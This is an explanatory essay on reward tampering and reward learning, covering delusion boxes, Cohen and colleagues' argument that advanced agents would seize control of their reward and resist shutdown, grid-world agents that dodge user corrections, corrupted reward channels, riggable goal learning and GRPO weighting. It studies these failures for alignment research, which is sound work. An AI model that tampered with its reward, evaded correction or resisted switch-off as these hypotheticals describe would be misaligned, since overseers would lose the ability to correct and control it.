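Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a built-in utility function, but it still uses the delusion box because that function depends only on observations. To avoid this, the function needs to depend on actions as well. The robot's history would include the 5 steps in which it fetched the picture and covered the lens, so a suitable function could give a low score to every later image of a tidy room.

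Everitt and colleagues prove that a function of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. This achieves little by itself, because the function they construct gives reward only while the agent follows that policy exactly. A designer who could write down that function could program the policy directly, without a planner. A useful function has to detect both success by routes the designer did not foresee and every sort of tampering, and nobody has a general method for writing one.

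Dewey also described an agent that is unsure which utility function is right. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, this agent weights each possible future by its probability and scores it with the mixture of utility functions it would hold if that future came about. In the post's example, a drone can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace, and what it learns along the way should change its view of where the customer wants the sandwich. But the drone might choose a route because of the opinions it would end up with. If flying to the customer's home somehow made it conclude that home deliveries were very valuable, it would have a reason to go there whatever the customer wanted.

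Bill Hibbard proposes to prevent wireheading by applying the utility function to the agent's model of the world instead of to its raw observations. A robot that remembers covering the camera still believes that the room is dirty, so covering the camera does not raise its utility. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

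Everitt and colleagues raise a problem that Hibbard's reply does not address. The utility function must read the model, and models can store the same belief in different ways. A model might store 90% confidence that the room is tidy as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the old format would reward the opposite of what the designer wanted, even though the new model was just as accurate.

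### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another repair keeps the reward function but changes which version of it the agent uses. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary planner at time k maximises

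Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

so it can gain by making Θₜ more generous. The repaired planner maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

and scores every future state with the function it has now. If the cleaning robot considers rewriting its camera program to output 1 for every picture, it predicts future pictures of a dirty room, runs today's program on them and gets 0. Rewriting the program gains it nothing.

How the agent responds to other people's changes to its reward function depends on a further design choice. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1.

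An ordinary planner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A repaired planner that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks, because collecting diamonds would score badly under its current reward function. A repaired planner that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. Whether the repaired agent lets people fix a mistake in its reward function therefore depends on whether it takes future changes to that function into account when it plans.

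These results require that the reward function not affect the world directly and that it score the state of the world rather than its own contents. The first condition fails if, for example, other agents can read the function, because an agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the planner that foresees corrections, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

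A robot that uses today's camera program still has reason to put the picture over the lens. The program gives that picture a 1, so the robot expects 95 from covering the camera and 72 from cleaning. Ring and Orseau had noted that Schmidhuber's design would not keep an agent away from the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the input as a separate problem, and suggest combining the present reward function with Hibbard's idea of scoring beliefs. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent with both features has no instrumental reason to tamper. They leave practical algorithms and tests of the designs to later work.

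The repair also needs a reward program that the agent can run on imagined futures. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, there is no such program, and the agent has to guess what makes the button go down.

### Advanced agents and the source of reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne started from that guess when they argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in the provision of their reward. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box whose screen displays a number from 0 to 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Cohen makes the box always right to set aside the problem of choosing a good reward.

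Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Either reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number that reaches the camera. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. The argument makes six assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
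3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it secure control over its reward.
6. If winning a contest is possible, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent then plans to maximise the number the camera records.

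Under the other two assumptions, covering the camera leads to catastrophe. People would switch off an agent that they caught holding up paper, so an agent planning for long-term reward has to stop them. There is also no natural point at which the agent has enough security, because reducing the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises its expected return. Cohen gives a comet as an example of a remaining threat. The agent would keep putting energy into defences, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

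### Which assumptions carry the argument

AIXI satisfies the assumptions about forming hypotheses and planning rationally more or less by definition. For such a planner, the first stage of the argument depends on the probability the agent assigns to the camera hypothesis and how much it stands to gain by testing it.

Suppose the cleaning robot does not know whether its reward depends on the room or on the picture. It can test this by covering the lens, which takes 5 steps, and looking at the reward on the sixth. If the reward depends on the room, the robot has wasted 6 steps and loses 5.4 in reward. If the reward depends on the picture, the robot gains 23, the difference between 95 and 72. The test is worthwhile if the robot gives the picture hypothesis a probability above 19%. With a million steps left, the possible loss is still 5.4, but the possible gain rises to about 100,000, so a probability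 of 1 in 18,500 is enough. In AIXI's terms, the robot would still run the test if the picture hypothesis took 14 more bits to describe than the room hypothesis.

A long horizon therefore makes up for a good deal of initial bias, but not an unlimited amount. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than one about planet Earth and a computer that can be interfered with, and a program that can only move pieces would have trouble testing the second hypothesis. But if an agent already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the camera hypothesis adds little to what it must represent.

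One of the interviewers suggested training the agent to have the bias by holding paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis can still fit this training if it includes an exception, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that cancels it. The exception makes the hypothesis somewhat more complex, so enough such training might work, and Cohen would like people to investigate it. For now, nobody knows how much bias a designer could create this way.

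Designers can also build agents for which other assumptions fail. An agent that plans only for its next few rewards gains little from experiments and has no time to seize control of anything, provided that it cannot keep the period from ending. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible. It avoids radically new plans because at least one of those models will predict that they go badly. Another proposal seals the agent in a room with a human operator, lets it act only by displaying text, and ends its period of reward before the operator opens the door. Any influence it has on the outside world then comes too late to affect its reward. Each of these designs has a drawback. The sealed agent, for instance, can help the world only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

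The step from tampering to taking over is harder to assess. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, and asked whether several advanced agents might keep one another in check. Cohen answered that such agents have little reason to fight each other, because the same defences could secure maximum reward for all of them with little sacrifice, leaving out only humans. This answer is persuasive if every agent is a long-term reward maximiser, but much less so if some have short horizons or different designs. The assumption about winning contests also treats people and machines as players in a game that one side wins. An agent that could secure nearly all of its reward by trading with people would be planning poorly if it started a fight it might lose. Cohen would presumably reply that a sufficiently advanced agent would not lose.

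Cohen presents the argument as conditional on agents being planners of this kind, so it survives Turner's objection that networks trained on reward need not be. Whether future systems will meet its assumptions remains uncertain. Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to agents of moderate ability. An agent that cannot protect itself does better by behaving, because it expects people to switch it off if it tampers. If this is right, good behaviour by a weaker planner is poor evidence about a stronger one with the same objective. For example, the cleaning robot facing a 30% chance of inspection behaved well only while it could not lock the door.

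### A right reward and a secure channel

Anyone who builds an agent that values reward has to get the reward right and also keep the agent from taking control of the process that delivers it. Success at one does not make up for failure at the other. The number on Cohen's magic box is perfect, but the agent still ends up acting to maximise what the camera reads. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", because it suggests that a more careful specification would have avoided the trouble. The grid-world agent that dodges its user has the opposite problem. It protects its reward function from all interference, but the function is wrong, so the agent goes on collecting rocks.

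The two requirements can also conflict. Designers rarely get a reward function right the first time, so they need a way to change it, but a planner might use or block any way they have. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between their two repaired planners depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user revise it.

Cohen notes that even an agent convinced that its reward came from the magic box might seek power to make sure that the world stayed good. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to protect the channel indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather change what the agent plans for, so that it has no reason to look for a way around them.

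## Reward as evidence about what people want

A robot that treats reward as evidence about what its owner wants has no reason to cover its camera, since that would only make the evidence less useful. But it needs a good model of where its rewards come from, and most known failures start with a bad model.

### Updating on a reward

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes what is valuable. Write x for a step, meaning what the agent does and what happens next, and u(x; θ) for the value of that step if θ is the truth. The agent cannot observe θ. It starts with a probability b(θ) for each possibility and applies Bayes' rule whenever it receives a reward r:

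new b(θ) = P(r | x, θ) × b(θ) / P(r | x)

The agent then picks the plan with the highest expected value of u under its current beliefs. Reward appears only in the observation model, P(r | x, θ), which is the agent's estimate of how likely reward r would be if θ were true.

Suppose the cleaning robot is equally unsure whether its owner wants a tidy room or a quiet one. It believes that a reward follows vacuuming with probability 0.9 if the owner wants tidiness and 0.2 if the owner wants quiet. It vacuums and gets a reward. Its belief in tidiness rises to

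0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Without a reward, the belief would have fallen to 0.11. Before vacuuming, the robot expects a reward with probability 0.55, so its belief afterward will average 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11, or about 0.5, which is where it started. The robot can therefore expect to learn something from vacuuming, but it cannot expect its belief to rise on average.

Now somebody covers the camera with a picture of a tidy room, and the robot vacuums again. The program gives the reward regardless of what the owner wants. A robot that accounts for the picture assigns the reward a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so its belief stays at 0.82. A robot that treats the reward as ordinary uses 0.9 and 0.2 again, and its belief wrongly rises to 0.95.

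### Evidentialism

In de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism, which concerns natural minds, the hidden quantity is "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. The view addresses a puzzle about reward in animals, which has to be simple enough for innate signals to deliver but is also supposed to be what the animal ultimately pursues. One alternative is to identify reward with achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. That leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal seems to be a form of learning, and learning already requires a target. On the evidentialist view, the target stays fixed and only the estimates change. People can also revise an estimate by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without any new signal from eating it.

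De Font-Reaulx answers the question of whether basic value exists by defining it through its role in the mind. One could explain the behaviour of a man who optimises for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. This definition is good enough for psychology, but an AI designer also needs the hidden quantity to be what people actually want.

An agent can learn from this sort of evidence without using Bayes' rule. It can use the temporal-difference update from the opening section, where V(s) is the estimated value of state s:

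V(s) ← V(s) + α × [o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size, s′ is the next state, and o is the observed signal, which replaces the usual reward. For the simple case where the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, de Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for the estimates to converge on the true values: the average of o, given the step and the true θ, equals u(x; θ). Noise does no harm because it averages out, but systematic error persists. For example, if healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar, the learner will overvalue sweets however long it eats them.

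An agent would use this same update if reward were its goal. A plain temporal-difference learner that happened to cover its camera would therefore learn to assign high value to covering it, whether we interpret reward as its goal or as evidence about what people want. The learner does not represent where the signal comes from, so it cannot discount a misleading signal.

### Reading a reward function in context

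A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the whole written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of those situations. The paper compares this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

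Their observation model assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the true reward function, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × average reward, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing a reward function. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w for the true reward, given the function the designer wrote. If two candidates assign the same reward to everything that can happen in training, the written function is not evidence for one over the other.

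Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava, but forgets about lava when writing the reward function. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 5% lava. A robot that inferred the designer's intent touched lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward function literally. In a harder version, the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw readings for each cell. The robot that inferred intent still avoided lava when the designer's function was fit directly to those readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

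Uncertainty alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20, each step subtracts 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10. Driving straight takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, for an expected return of 16. A detour takes 8 steps and returns 12. A robot that maximises expected return therefore drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions. In the worst case, the straight route returns 6 and the detour still returns 12, so the robot takes the detour.

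The robot also avoids good surprises. If the strange cell holds gold worth 10, the robot loses 14 by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this drawback and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that the true function is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and that designers make simple, independent mistakes. Real designers probably repeat the same mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the assumption about the true function, requiring only that the robot can do Bayesian inference over the candidates. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports that breaking up the design task makes it easier for designers and gives better results.

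### A person who teaches

People's actions can also reveal what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with building a helpful robot this way. A robot that copies the goals of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The standard method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but acting that way is a poor way to teach a robot.

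"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. The person knows θ, the parameters of the reward function, and the robot does not, but both receive the same reward for their joint actions. The robot always aims to do well by the person's standard, and only its knowledge of that standard changes. The person's teaching and the robot's learning don't have to be specified in advance, because both behaviours help the players earn more reward.

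"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, since they are worth slightly more. The robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90, for a total of 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as near indifference, it will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 at first and gains about 4 overall. This gain depends on the robot interpreting the person's choice correctly, so the robot still needs a good observation model.

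### When the reward channel is corrupt

An agent may not know which of its rewards to trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this by giving each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper scores an agent by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the facts from the beginning.

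If any corruption is possible, then no agent can do well. More exactly, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. To prove it, take any world and construct a twin in which each true reward y becomes 1 − y, with the corruption function adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects G in the first world over t steps, it collects t − G in the twin. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The most available in the twin is t − m, so the agent's regrets are

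first world: M − G
twin: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. For the house robot, either the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse. The robot cannot find out which is true, no matter how much it showers or bakes.

This is unsurprising, because unlimited corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Everitt and colleagues' next theorem is more worrying because it applies even when corruption is limited. Suppose a robot can go to any of ten rooms and stay there, the true rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms give false readings. The robot uses reward purely as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. After visiting every room, it stays in the one that looks best, say the room with a reading of 1. But if that room and the one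 with a reading of 0.1 had their readings swapped, the robot loses 0.9 on every step for ever, as would an agent that maximises observed reward. They conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

This is a worst case, and a robot that correctly believes that false readings are rare will do well in most of the worlds it considers likely. But the theorem shows that more time doesn't help. The robot learns about a room's reward only by being in that room, so it never gets evidence against a sensor that reads too high there.

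An agent can correct for corrupt evidence about a state's reward by observing that reward from other states. Suppose at most q states corrupt the evidence that the agent receives in them. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are false, so the majority must be right. If one state is corrupt, for example, observations from three states are enough. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

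| Source of evidence | What the agent can learn about | Can it overcome faulty sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The state it is in | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | States a few steps away | Not always |
| Stories | Any state a story can describe | Yes, if enough states are sound |
| Careful human evaluations | Any state, judged from a safe place such as the lab | Yes |

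The entry on watching a person bears on a dispute over whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is immune to corruption. Some AI safety researchers had argued that it is, because the robot has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two states. In one of them, the robot always misperceives the person's action and concludes that the person likes that state, so it stays there. This example is more contrived than the shower example, and they suggest that agents that learn this way may be less vulnerable than reward maximisers.

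Majority voting works when the errors depend on which state the agent is in. It does not correct a prejudice shared by all the stories, or the errors of a supervisor who misjudges the same thing every time. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" also tests a fallback for agents with no second source of evidence, based on Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantiliser. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the highest. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In a small grid with four good tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that paid 1 but was worth 0, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009, while a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765. With only one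 good tile, the same quantiliser averaged 0.049.

### Agents that steer their own learning

The robot with the vacuum cleaner could not expect to move its belief in a direction it chose. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies designs without this protection. In its main example, a child asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10, and the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants to score highly on whatever goal it ends up with will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both goals, since 9 is still more than 1.

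They call such a process riggable, because the goal that the agent can expect to end up with depends on what it does. In a grid-world version with a cost of 0.1 per move, they trained agents that behaved in odd ways:

- An agent that could work out that the mother would answer "banker" walked over to ask her anyway and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's standard.
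- When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent avoided them. Its rule left it half banker and half doctor until it asked, so it could take the money and credit itself with 4.9. By the parents' standard it earned −0.1.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate the process even when it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that it would aim for its opponent to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "White wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

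A process that Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable rules out all of this. In such a process, the right reward function depends on facts about the environment, and the agent only finds out what they are. This is the strict form of the evidential reading. The child's mistake is to let the parent's answer create the goal rather than reveal it. Dewey's sandwich drone has the same fault, since it might fly to the customer's home for the sake of the opinion it would form there.

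Armstrong and colleagues also show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designers tell the agent to maximise the reward function that people would have put in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written.

The conversion is less complete than it sounds, because somebody has to define what would have happened in the agent's absence, and that choice affects the result. In the grid world, the assumed default was a walk to the mother, which made her answer correct even where the father disagreed. More seriously, Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to get a great deal right in advance. They rarely can, which was the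 reason for having the agent learn the reward function.

### Means and ends

People's choices depend on what they expect to happen later as well as what they enjoy now. If Alice orders vegetables instead of ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes them will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends in this way can be disastrous.

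Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has only a small chance of succeeding at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, which has a large reward M, and then returns to the common state. If M = 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

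Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people rightly see it as a step towards the goal. Under the learned function, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while going round the cycle earns about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues consider the general case, in which the learned function mixes true reward with value, meaning expected future reward. With the numbers above, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to make the agent stay.

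It is easy to confuse reward with value when training from human preferences. The usual formula assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the rewards within each clip. If they also consider how promising the situation is when a clip ends, the formula counts that promise as reward for the last state. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned function equals the value function up to a constant when people compare single steps from the same starting point and the data are plentiful and link all the states.

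Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, an agent that Ibarz and co-workers trained on a learned reward function in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist never moves on to longer periods. In another case, people want a system to shut down, and the learned function rewards steps toward shutdown. The system could collect more reward by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely.

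The earlier result on shaping suggests that rewarding the agent for the change in value from one state to the next would have been safe. The trouble comes from rewarding it for the value itself on every step it stays put. Knox and co-workers found something similar in 2024. The optimal policies stay the same if the learned function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available, but agents did badly in tests when the function was only approximately right. Another possible repair is to fit people's choices with a formula that includes their expectations. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this can separate rewards from expectations perfectly, and their example leaves little room for error. However, their theorem covers only that three-state example, and they expect similar trouble mainly where the rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but unpleasant state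 is easy to stay in. It is an open question how often real tasks are like that.

### Consequences for alignment

An agent that treats reward as evidence has a reason to ask questions. Suppose the cleaning robot, which assigns probability 0.82 to the owner wanting tidiness, has ten days left. Each day is worth +1 if it does what the owner wants and −1 if it does the opposite. Vacuuming every day has an expected value of 6.4. Asking the owner first subtracts 1, but following the answer then earns +1 every day, for a total of 9, so the robot asks. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* extends this to agents that never perceive reward directly and must estimate it through experiments that may reduce their total reward.

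The robot that misread the covered camera has a belief of 0.95. It expects 9.1 from vacuuming every day, which is more than the 9 it expects from asking, so it doesn't ask. Its faulty observation model has given it the wrong answer and also removed its reason to check. Similarly, an uncertain agent has reason to obey an owner who tells it to stop if it treats the instruction as good evidence, but an agent that is confident, or thinks the owner is confused, has no such reason. Designers who want people to stay in control would therefore need either an agent that keeps some doubt about θ and trusts what people tell it, or a separate mechanism for switching it off.

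They would also need to build an agent that works this way. The theorems in this section mostly concern agents that hold explicit hypotheses and update them correctly. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) expect agents to come closer to this ideal as they grow more intelligent, but warn against relying too heavily on Bayesian results for neural networks, which update imperfectly. A language model may not even have a belief about θ for the reward to update, because its training procedure doesn't require one.

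## How reward changes a model during training

The usual methods for training language models convert each reward into a weight, which determines how much an update raises or lowers the probability of the answer that received the reward. What the model learns depends on the rewards for its other answers, what it already tends to write, and the prompt.

### The policy gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the network gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) for the reward that answer gets. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible answers. To raise J, a training algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases J fastest. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so

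∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

No computer can go through every possible answer. But the gradient of a logarithm satisfies ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The right-hand side is the average of the bracket over answers that the network itself writes. The algorithm can therefore estimate ∇J, the policy gradient, from a few of the network's answers. For each answer, it multiplies the reward by the direction that makes that answer more probable, and then it averages the results. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so in the basic method one reward at the end scales the update for every token, including any reasoning the model wrote before the answer.

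Now add a constant c to every reward. The extra term in the gradient is

c Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇[Σ π(y)] = c ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected update is unchanged. (The maze agent that stopped leaving its maze got the constant on every step, so longer paths collected more of it. Here each answer gets it exactly once.)

But individual updates do change. For example, suppose a network has one parameter z and two possible answers, A and B, and it writes A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With respect to z, the slope of log p is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p. When p is one half, writing A changes z by half of A's reward, and writing B changes it by minus half of B's reward.

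| Rewards for A and B | Change in z after writing A | Change in z after writing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

With rewards of 11 and 10, the updates are large and mostly cancel, so the network needs many samples to learn which answer is better. Subtracting the average reward, as in the last row, removes this noise. Practical algorithms therefore use the advantage, an answer's reward minus the network's average reward, so a reward of 10 makes an answer less likely if the network averages 12.

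Utility functions also have no natural zero, so none of this counts against reading reward as utility. This argument does not cover the size of the numbers.

### Rewards within a group

GRPO, the method from the opening section, estimates the average score from a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts that average from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem and one passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The passing answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

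| Scores | Weights with rescaling | Weights without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 and three of −0.58 | 0.75 and three of −0.25 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 and three of −0.58 | 75 and three of −25 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.73 and three of −0.58 | 0.0075 and three of −0.0025 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because training rescales rewards, multiplying one problem's reward by 100 does not make that problem count a hundred times as much. Rescaling also gives a difference of 0.01, which may be noise in a reward model, the same effect as the difference between passing and failing. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero and slightly weakens the smallest differences. The model learns nothing from a problem when all four answers are perfect or all four fail.

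Under expected utility theory, multiplying the payoff of one outcome by 100 normally changes which gambles an agent should take. GRPO discards the scale of each prompt's rewards before updating the network's parameters. A network trained this way could still develop preferences about how to trade one task against another, but those preferences could not have come from the scale of the rewards.

Some variants skip the rescaling. Zichen Liu and co-workers proposed Dr. GRPO in 2025 because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. With rescaling, a passing answer gets a weight of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, and 1 if half the group passes. Without rescaling, the weights are 0.875 and 0.5. The absolute size of the reward then matters again, so the designer must choose it with more care.

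### Points from different games

Researchers met the problem of scale earlier, when they trained a single network to play many Atari video games with very different scoring scales. Winning a point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while in Ms. Pac-Man eating a pellet adds 10 and eating a ghost adds at least 200. If one network learns both games from raw scores, the updates from Ms. Pac-Man are so much larger than those from Pong that the network mostly learns Ms. Pac-Man.

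Scores differ widely in scale between games, and the usual fix was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. This makes reward sizes similar across games but can change the goal within a game. In Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost is then worth no more than eating a pellet, which gives the agent less incentive to chase ghosts.

In 2018 Matteo Hessel and co-workers at DeepMind used a method called PopArt, which keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game. The network learns from rescaled returns, with each return G converted to (G − μ)/σ. Because μ and σ change as the agent improves, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at each change to keep its predictions in points the same. For example, with μ at 100 and σ at 50, an output of 2 stands for 200 points. If μ moves to 120 and σ to 80, the adjusted layer outputs 1, which still stands for 200. Using this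 method, one network with a single set of parameters exceeded median human performance across 57 games.

This is the case behind Drexler's remark that rewards are not commensurate. The difference in points doesn't mean that a ghost is worth 200 rallies of Pong. The engineers chose a scale that made learning work, and the best way to play each game stayed the same. If the agent had valued points, rescaling would have changed its preferences between games, but it never had to choose between them because each game ran separately. The example shows that engineers can set the scale of reward for convenience in training, but it doesn't rule out that a trained agent could come to value points.

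### Accurate graders and good teachers

During training, an error in the reward affects a model only through the updates it causes, and a model can learn more slowly from a grader that ranks answers more accurately. If reward is instead what an agent values, any error in the reward is an error in the agent's values.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Noam Razin and co-workers, proves that if reward variance is low for the initial policy, both the reward model's score and the true reward rise slowly under the policy gradient. Reward variance is how much the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to write. Reward models are usually compared by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

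Suppose a policy writes four answers with equal probability. An accurate reward model ranks them perfectly, scoring them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 from worst to best. A flawed one swaps the top two, scoring the same answers 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The best answer's advantage is 0.015 under the accurate model and 0.275 under the flawed one, so the flawed model initially pushes the policy towards the best answer about 18 times as hard. But it pushes even harder towards the second-best answer, and with enough training the policy would settle there. The flawed model is therefore better only for short training runs. GRPO's rescaling would enlarge the small differences between the accurate model's scores, along with any noise in them.

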